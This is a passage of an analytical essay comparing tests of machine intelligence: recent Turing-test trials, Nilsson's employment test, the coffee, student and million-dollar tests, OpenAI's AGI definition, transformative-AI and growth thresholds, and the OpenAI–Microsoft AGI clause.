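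There were 37 games of each kind. Interrogators correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, in 36 of them, so its win rate was 3 per cent. In the man-woman games they were right only 16 times. (One sentence in the results section swaps these two scores, but the abstract and the statistical tables agree on which is which.)

The men therefore won 57 per cent of their games, a higher benchmark than the 50 per cent Jones and Bergen used. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent would exceed it, GPT-5's 59 per cent would only just exceed it, and LLaMA's 56 per cent would fall short. But with only 37 games, the men's true win rate could be anywhere between 41 and 72 per cent, and the men and interrogators in Christchurch were different people from those in San Diego. For both reasons, the benchmark can't separate results as close as these.

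Temtsin and colleagues suggest that short time limits may explain why models passed elsewhere. Their own games against the computer lasted 14 minutes on average and the man-woman games 24 minutes, and only four of the 74 games finished within five minutes. The length of a game did not predict whether the verdict was right, but this is weak evidence against their suggestion because only one verdict in the computer games was wrong, which left little variation to analyse.

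GPT-4-Turbo's instructions may have mattered more. In the prompt, it was a student at Canterbury who answered in formal language, in no more than two sentences, but with frequent grammatical errors. The prompt also included an instruction to pause before answering, as if thinking and typing, but a language model can't control when its text appears on someone's screen. Unless the software added a delay, the speed of the replies alone could have revealed that they came from a machine.

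### A test in Finnish

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected the machine to fail because models are trained on much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs greatly from the written language. In earlier imitation games, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as members of the Finnish majority. The researchers registered their prediction in advance and ran 36 games in May 2026 with OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2.

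Each interrogator sent the same question to a person and to the model, saw both answers together and chose the one they thought was human, then repeated this at least twice more before giving a final verdict. Games had no time limit and took between 30 and 100 minutes. The researchers described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt, rather than writing a persona themselves. It suggested instructions to seem ordinary instead of clever, to hesitate, forget details and contradict itself now and then, and to avoid lists and balanced arguments. This seems to weaken Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out what makes someone seem human.

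Seventeen final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong, and three were too uncertain to count. The prediction failed, although 36 games are enough to detect only a large effect. The model would have failed by the study's criterion only if interrogators had been right at least about two times in three. The software also helped the model by giving it the approximate length of the human's answer so that it could write one of similar length.

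Interrogators relied on colloquial language in 23 of the 178 judgements they made during play, and only two of the 23 were right, although language had been the most reliable clue in imitation games between people. One interrogator asked what the witnesses would tell their ten-year-old selves. The first answer, in colloquial Finnish with a comma missing, was not to worry so much about what other people think. The second recommended exercise and buying Bitcoin at 18. The interrogator wrongly chose the first as the human because of its style. Interrogators did somewhat better when they looked for personal memories and tastes, or for known weaknesses of language models.

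### Why the results differ

| Trial | Machine | Instructions | Length of game | Interrogators right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Bergen, first two studies | GPT-4.5 | Young persona with slang | Up to 5 minutes | 27% |
| Jones and Bergen, third study | GPT-5 | Same persona | 15 minutes | 41% |
| Temtsin and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Student, formal language | No limit, average 14 minutes | 97% |
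| Segersven and Henttonen | ChatGPT 5.2 | Written by the model | No limit, 30 to 100 minutes | 47% |

Under every proposed pass mark, a machine that wins one game in 37 fails and GPT-4.5 with its persona passes. The choice of pass mark affects the verdict only for results near the middle, such as LLaMA's.

The length of the games doesn't explain much either. The Finnish games were the longest, and the interrogators did no better than chance. However, they asked only about five questions each, so longer games did not necessarily involve more questioning.

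The model and its prompt probably account for most of the gap. GPT-4-Turbo was the oldest of the four models, and Jones and Bergen found that changing the prompt alone could move a model's win rate by 37 percentage points. But they can't explain all of it, because ELIZA won 23 per cent of its games in the San Diego study and GPT-4-Turbo won 3 per cent in Christchurch, though hardly anyone would call ELIZA the better conversationalist. The more likely reason is that the Christchurch interrogators took more care. They played once, in a laboratory, after practising, while the online players worked through several games in a row.

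Testing a recent model with a good persona under the Christchurch conditions would show how much that care matters. The Finnish result is a good reason to repeat the trial now, although Temtsin and colleagues think progress between models has been incremental and that several more generations may have to pass before a repeat is worthwhile.

All four trials kept Turing's rule that the players type. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people judged spoken dialogues and were right 73 per cent of the time, so machines still seem easier to recognise in speech than in text. Nine AI models averaged 45 per cent on the same task.

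### Scoring Turing's forecast

Turing's 1950 forecast specified a date, a level of play and a size of machine, and the level of play has been reached. He predicted that the average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes, and Jones and Bergen's interrogators were right 27 per cent of the time against GPT-4.5. GPT-4-Turbo's failure in Christchurch doesn't count against the forecast, because Turing said only that such a program would be possible, and one success is enough to show that. A sceptic could still object that undergraduates and paid volunteers are not a sample of the public. Also, with the basic prompt, neither model was taken for human even 30 per cent of the time among the undergraduates.

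A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Large language models pass the Turing test* says Turing's forecast was 25 years late, which is right if the 2025 results are the first good evidence. Counting Eugene Goostman's result would make it 14 years late. But Eugene Goostman fooled only ten of 30 judges, and a program with a true win rate of 20 per cent could have done the same by chance.

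Another commenter in the same discussion claims that ELIZA would have passed in 1966. ELIZA came close to Turing's figure with the Prolific group, at 27 per cent. But some interrogators judged it to be human because it didn't behave like a modern chatbot, and nobody could have made that mistake in 1966. A third commenter identified a machine with two questions, first asking it to count the words in a sentence and then asking whether it was sure. Turing's forecast was about the average interrogator, who seldom asks such questions.

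The machine that passed was far bigger than the one Turing had in mind. LLaMA-3.1-405B has 405 billion adjustable numbers, usually stored in 16 bits each:

405 × 10^9 × 16 ≈ 6.5 × 10^12 bits

That is about 6,500 times his figure of 10^9. A smaller program might also succeed, so this doesn't prove that 10^9 is too small, but a model of the same kind limited to 10^9 bits could contain only about 62 million numbers. Turing was right about the hardware, since many home computers sold in 2000 had about 10^9 bits of memory. They lacked the program, which he had identified as the main problem.

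His guess that speed needed no improvement was much less accurate. LLaMA does roughly 810 billion additions and multiplications to produce each word or part of a word. The Manchester computer did about a thousand operations a second, so it would have needed about 25 years to produce one.

In 1952 Turing said it would be "at least 100 years" before a machine could succeed in a game with no questions barred, an estimate that now looks too cautious. The Finnish interrogators could ask anything, with no time limit, and did no better than chance. But Turing was talking about a jury with a single witness, so the Finnish games test his estimate only approximately.

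Turing's last prediction was that by 2000 one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. Researchers have more often asked people about sentience or consciousness, and the answers depend heavily on the wording. In a 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, a research organisation, one in five US adults said that some AI systems were already sentient. When the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 US residents to answer on a scale, about two-thirds saw at least some possibility that ChatGPT has experiences. Neither survey measured how many people would say that machines think.

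The prediction depends only on whether a speaker expects an argument, though, not on a majority. It has come true in casual use, where chatbots display "Thinking" while they prepare an answer and few users object. It was still false among educated people in 2026, as the replies to the *Nature* comment by Chen and his co-authors show.

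## Criteria that ask whether a machine could hold a job

GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games in San Diego, but most of the conversations included small talk. An employer could not have used the result to decide whether to hire it. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) says that such contests reward the wrong skill. He writes that chatbots in the Loebner Prize had to imitate human typing errors to fool the judges, and that this may have mattered more than intelligence. Developers now mainly want systems that do useful work.

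Dissatisfaction with conversation as a test predates language models. Cohen (2005) reports in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?* that critics found Turing's test too behavioural, too dependent on language and too remote from the physical world. In the same issue of *AI Magazine*, Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed replacing the conversation test with an employment test.

### Nilsson's employment test

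In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) discussed whether machines capable of reasoning, judgement and perception would cause unemployment. In his 2005 article, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, he used jobs as a measure of machine intelligence.

Nils Nilsson started from the claim that a machine with human-level intelligence should be able to do many of the things people do, including paid work. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) quotes his conclusion that human-level AI "would necessarily imply" that machines could do most paid tasks. AI programs pass his employment test when they can perform the jobs people ordinarily perform. Until then, the fraction of those jobs that machines can perform acceptably measures progress.

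The Foresight Institute, a technology research organisation, reprints Nilsson's sample of 22 job titles, which includes financial examiner, paralegal, geographer, marriage counsellor, roofer's helper and dishwasher. The sample came from a list of more than 1,500 jobs, according to Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). At least eight of the 22 jobs are mainly manual, and a forecast about cognitive work has to leave them out. A machine without a body could therefore do at most 14 of the jobs, or 64 per cent.

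Turing thought success in his game was good enough evidence of thinking, but conceded that a thinking machine might fail. Nilsson argued instead that a machine with human-level intelligence must be able to do the jobs. If he was right, a machine that can't do them lacks human-level intelligence, but one that can doesn't necessarily have it.

If anything closes the gap, it is Nilsson's view of how to build the machine. He wanted a single "educable" system with a modest set of built-in abilities, which people could teach to do any of the jobs, rather than thousands of special-purpose programs, one for each job. His slides give Turing's child machine as an example. In *Eye on the Prize*, Nilsson (1995) did expect general programs to use specialised ones as tools, much as people do.

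Nilsson anticipated that some colleagues would call the employment test far too difficult. He replied by asking what they thought human-level AI meant, since humans do all of those jobs. But no one person does them all. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* prefers Nilsson's test to its rivals but doubts that any single human could pass vocational exams for a long list of jobs. Many people could learn most of those jobs one at a time, though, which is a good reason to require that the machine be able to learn.

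Nilsson also amended the test to ask only whether people could automate a job, not whether they had done so. MIRI notes that he made this change because he expected many jobs to disappear, as the making of buggy whips had. The amended test separates capability (what a system can do when someone tries it) from deployment (how much of the work people use it for).

### What the fraction leaves open

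Nilsson wrote of both jobs and tasks, and the fraction depends heavily on which you count. A task is a piece of work with its own result, such as washing a plate. A job is the bundle of tasks that an employer pays one person to do. Restaurants have had machines to do the task of washing plates for more than a century, but they still employ people as dishwashers because somebody has to scrape the plates, load the machine, scrub the pans and put everything away.

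Forecasts of job losses can differ widely depending on whether they assess whole occupations or the tasks of individual workers. In a well-known 2013 forecast, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that automation could eliminate 47 per cent of US jobs. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* explains that researchers first gave occupations a 1 or a 0, depending on whether computer-controlled equipment could do the job's tasks, given enough data. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at 9 per cent by looking instead at the tasks that individual workers reported, which vary among people with the same job title.

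Even when everyone agrees on what a machine can do, the share of work it can do depends on the unit used to measure work. Suppose an accountant's job has ten tasks, and software takes over nine of them, from matching invoices with payments to drafting the annual accounts. Those nine tasks used to fill 32 of the accountant's 40 hours a week, and a bookkeeper could have done them for $25 an hour. The tenth task, checking and signing the accounts, takes the other eight hours and requires a qualified person at $60 an hour.

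| Unit | Done by software | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Tasks | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Hours | 32 of 40 | 80% |
| Pay | $800 of $1,280 | 62.5% |

Weighting by pay makes sense for measuring economic effects, but it is a poor guide to how much thinking a machine can do, because pay also depends on how scarce the workers are and on who holds a licence.

"Acceptably" also needs a standard. *Beyond the Turing Test*, a post on the blog Am I Stronger Yet?, sets it at the point where employers would stop paying people to do the task. This compares the machine with the people who currently do the work, who are usually better at it than an average person. The post concedes that employers might also switch to a worse machine because it is cheap, but predicts that they will prefer quick, poor work in only a small set of jobs.

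MIRI suggests a more direct standard, a vocational exam for each job, like the written and driving exams for a US commercial driver's licence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that such exams can mislead because they were designed to distinguish between people. An examiner of lawyers, for example, can assume that every candidate will remember a meeting from that morning, so the exam doesn't test for it. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* lists tasks and workers' abilities as other ways to describe an occupation, and points out that requirements change as a career advances. A machine that does acceptable work as a junior paralegal may therefore be unable to do a senior paralegal's job.

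The fraction would also be the same whether one system did a thousand jobs or a thousand systems did one each. Adams and colleagues call the second arrangement the "big switch statement", in which a simple harness picks the right specialised program for each task. The difference may not matter to a company that wants to cut its wage bill, but it would have mattered to Nilsson, because a collection of fixed programs can't learn a new job.

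Language models fit neither description well. Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, calls them narrow systems that look general because their range is broad compared with any individual's. He thinks this range covers only the kinds of task that the internet has examples of. Nobody knew how to do many of those tasks a century ago, and people will keep inventing new ones. If he is right, a model could do most of the jobs on today's list but be unable to keep up as the list changes. He was writing about the models of 2023. Newer models have produced proofs of open mathematical problems, which count against a strict version of his claim but don't show that a model could learn an unfamiliar job.

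### Coffee and a degree

Testing a machine on 1,500 jobs would be expensive, and several people have proposed a single trial instead. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, unintentionally supplied one in 2007, when he predicted in *PC World* that no robot would ever be able to enter a stranger's home and make coffee. Adams and colleagues turned his prediction into a test, which they described as a special case of Nilsson's.

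The robot starts at the door of a typical home. It has to knock or ring, explain itself to a householder who has no special knowledge of robots, find the kitchen, locate the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it. Unlike a test of conversation, this one requires sight, movement and the handling of objects. The robot must also discover what the problems are, whereas most robotics tests present a problem that the engineers have already set up.

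Adams and colleagues thought it would be extremely difficult to cheat on the test. Engineers could store a database of every coffee maker on the market, but not the exact movements for every cupboard, pot and tin. They argued that the only economical method was to build a robot that could learn any similar chore, as a ten-year-old could after a week of practice in different homes.

Proponents of the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, may have been too confident that passing it requires general intelligence. MIRI points out that Google's driverless cars did something an AI scientist of the 1960s might have taken for general intelligence, but they relied on very precise maps that the company had made in advance. A company could similarly train a robot only to make coffee, in thousands of kitchens, until it could do so in almost any kitchen but still couldn't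 boil an egg. A tester could expose this by adding a chore at the last minute. The test has a more basic drawback for forecasting cognitive work, because a machine could do every office job and still fail for lack of hands.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, proposed the "robot college student test" in 2012. He would call a robot an AGI if it could enrol in a human university, take classes as humans do and get its degree. The test requires years of learning in several subjects, with teachers who have not designed their courses for machines.

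A machine could get through most of Goertzel's test by already knowing the syllabus. Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* notes that language models can now pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. Such a model doesn't meet Goertzel's wording, which requires it to take the classes, but attending lectures on what it already knows would add nothing. An exam at the end of a course is evidence that a human student has learned something, because the student could not have passed it at the start. A fair version for machines would give the same exam before and after the course, or teach material that did not exist when the developers trained the model.

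MIRI thought the student test was probably harder than the coffee test. The two turned out to be hard in different ways, since a model can pass the exams without being able to handle physical objects.

### A million dollars

In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed giving an AI $100,000 and instructing it to make $1 million on a retail web platform "in a few months". The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person could approve various steps, open the bank account and sign documents. Suleyman says he wants to know what the machine can do, not whether it is intelligent as such. He uses the term "artificial capable intelligence" for a system that passes, and places it between the AI of 2023 and AGI.

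The test adds a long chain of dependent steps, with suppliers and customers who have their own interests. It also has an objective score, or seems to, but the instruction doesn't specify whether the million is sales or profit. Suppose that the AI spends the whole $100,000 on goods, sells them at a 5 per cent loss, spends what is left on more goods, and carries on in this way. Its total sales after n rounds are

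$95,000 × (1 − 0.95^n) / 0.05

After 15 rounds it has sold goods worth about $1.02 million and has about $46,000 left, a result a shop assistant could match by marking everything down.

If the million means profit, an AI could pass by luck. A fair bet that turns $100,000 into $1 million wins one time in ten. An AI that staked all its money on one fashionable product might therefore pass now and then without much skill at business, and a company that ran the test many times could publicise only the successful run. Requiring a profit in most of a large number of attempts would fix this, but it would be expensive. The test would also still need a rule for how much of the work the human helper may do while "approving" it.

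### Trials by an employer

Employers interview people to judge whether they can do a job. Am I Stronger Yet? explains why this works badly for machines. An interview samples a few abilities and relies on the interviewer's sense of what else a person with those abilities can do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that this sense fails with AI, because a program may be excellent at one task and useless at a closely related one. Interview questions also require little background knowledge, unlike deciding how to change a product plan after a competitor's announcement. The post therefore recommends trial projects that would take a skilled person hours, days or longer.

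Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, described a version of this on Lenny Rachitsky's podcast in July 2025. He called it the "economic Turing test" and said that he had not invented it. An employer takes on a worker under contract for a month or three months and then decides whether to hire. If the employer decides to hire and the worker turns out to be a machine, the machine has passed for that particular role. (Mann added a threshold for the whole economy, based on the share of jobs, weighted by money, in which machines can pass.)

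Mann's rule, like Turing's test, conceals whether the worker is a machine, but it gives the judge a better reason to be careful, since the employer is spending real money on the work. However, concealment can make good work count against a machine, because a bookkeeping program that answers every message in two seconds at four in the morning may reveal what it is. Someone who wanted an easy pass would choose an undemanding role and an inattentive employer. Even an attentive employer may not see enough during the trial. If a worker makes a disastrous mistake once every two years on average, at random times, there is about an 88 per cent chance that a three-month trial will include no such mistake.

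Ng's Turing-AGI Test judges a machine by its work, without requiring it to pretend to be human. The candidate, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and Zoom. A judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it in advance. For example, the judge might train the candidate as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with ongoing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

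Ng objects to ordinary benchmarks because developers know the questions beforehand and adjust their models to them, at least indirectly. Keeping the work secret prevents this, and the training period tests for the educability that Nilsson wanted. The test's weak point is the choice of work. Companies already use chatbots to answer customers, so a judge who chose call-centre work could pass a system built for that purpose. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task that a human can, and a single job is a very small sample of those tasks. A machine that fails at one kind of job in ten would pass a single randomly chosen trial 90 per cent of the time, but it would pass all of thirty such trials only about 4 per cent of the time.

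### The accountant's signature

An accountant whose software does nine tasks in ten is a hard case for these tests, and the verdict depends on what the accountant's checking and signing contribute. The law might require a qualified person's signature even though the accountant reads the accounts and never finds anything to change. Alternatively, the accountant might regularly catch serious errors.

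| Test | Nothing to correct | Serious errors to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Employment test, counting jobs the machine could do | Passed | Failed |
| Employment test, counting tasks | Nine in ten or better | Nine in ten at most |
| Am I Stronger Yet?, counting tasks that people no longer do for pay | Nine in ten | Nine in ten |
| Suleyman's rule, applied to accounting | Passed, since a person may sign | Doubtful, since the person is doing some of the work |
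| Mann's trial | Passed if the role is to prepare accounts, failed if it includes signing them | Failed if the errors come to light during the trial |
| Ng's trial | Passed if the judge asks only for finished accounts | Failed if a skilled accountant makes fewer errors |

Passing the coffee test or the student test does not show that a machine could hold a job in accounting. A robot can make coffee without being able to read a balance sheet, and an accounting degree alone does not entitle anyone to sign a company's accounts.

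Both versions would look the same to an observer who saw only who was working in the office. To tell them apart, the firm could give the accountant a mix of accounts prepared by the software and by experienced colleagues, without saying which were which. If the software's accounts needed no more correction than the colleagues', the accountant's signature would not be needed to make up for a lack of ability in the software. Two forecasters who bet on when machines will be able to do an accountant's job should agree in advance whether a missing licence counts as a failure.

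### Jobs that change when machines arrive

Employers seldom replace a worker with a machine and leave everything else unchanged. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argues that automation replaces people in some tasks and makes the tasks that only people can do more valuable. If automation leaves an accountant with only eight hours a week of checking for each client, the accountant can look after five clients instead of one. A firm with five accountants might then dismiss four of them. Or it might lower its prices, attract more clients and keep all five, whose job would have the same title but different tasks.

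Researchers at MIT and Carnegie Mellon reached a similar conclusion before ChatGPT existed. MIT Better World's *Reinventing Jobs* describes how Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Tom Mitchell used a rubric to rate how suitable work was for machine learning. They expected employers to reorganise occupations rather than eliminate them, because people and machines would contribute different skills. Language models have since widened what machines contribute, which weakens the forecast but not the observation that a job is a set of tasks that employers can regroup.

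This is a problem for Nilsson's fraction whichever list of jobs it uses. Suppose the list always consists of current jobs. Machines learn to do 40 of 100 jobs, employers stop hiring people for those, and people find 40 new jobs that machines can't do. The fraction rises to 40 per cent and then falls back to zero, and this could repeat forever even as the machines improved. Nilsson's appeal to capability avoids this problem by keeping the old jobs on the list.

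But a fixed list of jobs goes out of date. Autor reports that agriculture employed 41 per cent of US workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000, mostly because of technologies such as automated machinery. Under a test based on the jobs of 1900, tractors and harvesters would count as enormous progress towards human-level AI. A forecaster can reduce this problem by using a recent list, restricting it to cognitive work and stating its date in the resolution criterion. A more thorough remedy is to add jobs that nobody has automated or trained a machine for, and measure how long the machine takes to learn them.

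### Licences and trust

People can keep doing a job that machines could do just as well. Am I Stronger Yet? mentions regulations that reserve medical or legal work for licensed people, employers who are slow to adapt or wary of a machine's unfamiliar mix of strengths and weaknesses, and tasks that are hard to separate from a larger job. It concludes that counting displaced workers gives a late signal, since the machine may have reached human level well before anyone loses a job. Critics can fairly object that the test doesn't measure cognition if a machine can fail it because it lacks a licence.

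Counting capability answers much of this, as does a trial in which the employer doesn't know which worker is the machine. But an employer's distrust can be a reasonable estimate of a program's reliability, for example when the program is right 99 times in 100 and makes a bizarre mistake the other time. Responsibility is a separate matter from ability. When accounts turn out to be false, a court can fine the person who signed them or take away their licence. A program has nothing to lose, and better reasoning would not change that. So for jobs where clients are paying partly for someone to hold responsible, a machine's failure may not be evidence about how well it thinks.

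### Jobs done without intelligence

The human computers of Turing's day did cognitive work, and machines took over their entire job, but few people concluded that pocket calculators think. Chess is a similar warning. MIRI quotes Allen Newell and his co-authors, who wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They also cautioned, more wisely as it turned out, that there might be some trick that worked as differently from human thought as a wheel does from a leg. In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machines very close to ultra-intelligence. Computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, but the programs that did so could do nothing else.

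Defenders of the employment test can answer that the calculator and the chess program each had a single skill, while Nilsson's educable system would have to learn thousands. The more unrelated jobs a system learns from ordinary instruction, the less plausible it is that it has a separate trick for each. This resembles Shieber's defence of the Turing test against Block's lookup table, and it has the same limit, because Searle's argument would be no weaker if his man with the rule book did a paralegal's work.

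## Criteria set by the whole economy

Nilsson's employment test goes through jobs one at a time, but other criteria apply to the economy as a whole. These measure what machines can do, how much they change the economy, or how much money they earn. The criteria may be met at very different times, because a machine that can do most work doesn't change the economy until people use it, and even then it may earn its owner little.

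### "Most economically valuable work"

The best-known criterion of capability is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides this into two requirements: breadth across kinds of work, and enough autonomy to work without a person directing each step. "Outperform" is stricter than Nilsson's "acceptably", because a system that did every job exactly as well as the people now doing it would pass his test but fail OpenAI's.

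To decide whether a system meets the definition, a judge would need a list of the work, a rule for weighting it, a group of humans for comparison and a limit on supervision. The charter includes none of these. It also doesn't limit the work to cognitive tasks, so nursing, farming and bricklaying count, and a system without a body can't do a large part of the work. Paraphrases of the definition can also change the result. Fortune (2025) describes OpenAI's AGI as able to do most valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human", which excludes manual work and lets a system qualify by matching humans rather than outperforming them. Another OpenAI page, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, calls AGI systems "generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention work.

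OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 showed how much discretion such criteria leave. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Business Standard notes that the launch materials did not formally claim AGI. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" days before.

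The published scores weren't enough to decide the matter. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of realistic office tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow with several steps. Such a score would measure the share of the world's work that Astra could do only if the tasks were a representative sample of all paid work. OpenAI has its own benchmark of economically valuable work, GDPval, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left it out.

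### Work without a unit

The word "most" implies that work can be added up. This is difficult for cognitive work because, as Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott observes in *I Do Not Think It Means What You Think It Means* (Scott, 2022), it has neither a crisp definition nor a measure. Nineteenth-century physicists defined physical work as "weight lifted through a height", which helped engineers design and compare machines. Scott observes that the lack of a similar definition and measure for cognitive work makes it harder to predict what machines will do to it.

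Raising a tonne of bricks by ten metres takes about 98,000 joules, whether a crane lifts them all at once or a labourer carries them up in fifty loads of 20 kilograms. If the crane raises nine tonnes out of ten to that height, it does 90 per cent of the lifting, a figure nobody can reasonably dispute. There is no comparable way to calculate a machine's share of the work in an office where one person settles a lawsuit, another answers a hundred emails and a third decides not to buy a competitor.

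Scott looked for a substitute in information theory and in the work of Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI. Solomonoff treated each explanation of some observations as a computer program, and gave shorter programs more weight. On this view, good cognitive work compresses, so a concise explanation of many phenomena is worth more than a long explanation of one. This is an attractive account of science, but a statistician cannot use it. Solomonoff proved that no computer can carry out his method exactly, and it is hard to see how anyone would apply it to work such as settling a lawsuit.

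In practice, people count tasks, hours or pay instead. In the earlier example of an accountant whose software takes over nine tasks in ten, the software's share is 90 per cent of tasks, 80 per cent of hours and 62.5 per cent of pay. All three shares are above half, so the software does "most" of the work by any of these measures. If the remaining task took up 60 per cent of the accountant's week, the software would still do most of the tasks but only 40 per cent of the hours.

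The lack of a natural unit for work is a smaller problem than the comparison with physics suggests, because joules don't measure the value of physical work either. A waiter who holds a heavy tray still for an hour does no work on the tray in the physicist's sense, and a builder charges for a wall, not for the energy used to build it. Forecasters can agree on an artificial unit instead, such as the hours that people in a named country spent on each task in a named year. If they leave "most work" undefined, they can't expect to agree later on whether the forecast came true.

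### A change like the industrial revolution

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". This definition doesn't compare machines with people, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities. For instance, it could speed up biological research enormously but be unable to run a shop.

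Karnofsky knew that this was vague and listed more specific conditions, any one of which would be enough:

- AI does everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit with driving such a transition.
- AI can perform, unaided and at a similar cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or more than half of the world's wages.
- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes the main driver of such a transition.

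The condition about jobs and wages is a criterion of capability, close to Nilsson's, and is the easiest of the three to check. It sets a limit on cost and fixes the list of jobs at a given date, so the list doesn't change as machines take jobs over. Historians would have to judge the other two in retrospect. People living through the industrial revolution didn't have a name for it, and the term became common in English only after Arnold Toynbee's lectures of the 1880s, a century after the main inventions.

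Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone argued in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that writers were using "transformative AI" for changes of very different sizes. They proposed three levels, all requiring "practically irreversible" change. AI is *narrowly transformative* if the change is mostly in one domain, such as warfare or education. It is *transformative* if the change affects most important aspects of life, as electricity did, and one sign would be a widespread rise in productivity. It is *radically transformative* if the change matches the agricultural or industrial revolution, which was Karnofsky's standard for "transformative AI".

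Their version makes it easier to say what a forecast is about. Two people can both predict "transformative AI by 2040" when one expects a change on the scale of electricity and the other a change on the scale of the invention of farming. Their version doesn't make the forecast much easier to settle, since nobody can observe in 2040 that a change will prove irreversible.

### Thresholds on growth

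Forecasters have used growth in world output to quantify the idea of a transition. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI more precisely as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. In 2021 her colleague Tom Davidson examined the case for "explosive growth", which he defined as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. At that rate output would double in a little over two and a half years, compared with 23 years at the recent rate of about 3 per cent.

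Published statistics can settle whether Davidson's threshold has been met, but not Cotra's, because hers is a conditional that describes, in economic units, what the software could do. If the software existed but companies were slow to use it, growth would stay low and her condition might still be true.

Even with a simple growth threshold, forecasters have to name the organisation whose figures count and say whether later revisions matter. A lower threshold also needs a rule about recoveries. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, during the pandemic, and rose by about 6 per cent in 2021, so a bet on growth above 5 per cent would have paid out in 2021 for reasons unconnected with AI.

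More seriously, growth thresholds can miss the events they're modelled on. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated that British output per person grew by well under 1 per cent a year until about 1830, by which time steam engines and cotton mills had been spreading for decades. Someone in 1800 who was waiting for explosive growth would have missed the Industrial Revolution already under way.

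### The $100 billion clause

OpenAI and Microsoft had a practical reason to define AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes an arrangement under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison points out that such a contract needs a more concrete definition than the charter's.

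In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed the year before to define AGI by profit. According to documents OpenAI gave its investors, AGI would be reached when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* summarises the same report as a two-part test, in which the systems also had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. OpenAI was losing money at the time and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

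The reported wording was about the ability to make $100 billion, which somebody would have had to judge from forecasts of sales and costs, whereas an accountant could check money already made. Profit is also poor evidence of general intelligence. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising. A machine that could do every office job might earn its maker very little if several competitors sold one just as good, because competition would pass most of the gain to customers.

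According to Fortune, OpenAI alone could originally decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so prematurely. In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Verification would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at verification or in 2030, whichever came first.

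A panel of experts can settle a dispute without a good definition, much as a jury can decide what counts as reasonable care. Panels suit contracts better than forecasts about technology, because a forecaster has to predict the experts' opinions as well as the machine's abilities.

The panel's role in the partnership seems to have lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said in a joint statement, quoted by Willison, that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced new terms. The payments continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. Willison infers from the wording that the AGI clause is gone, and The Decoder reports the same.

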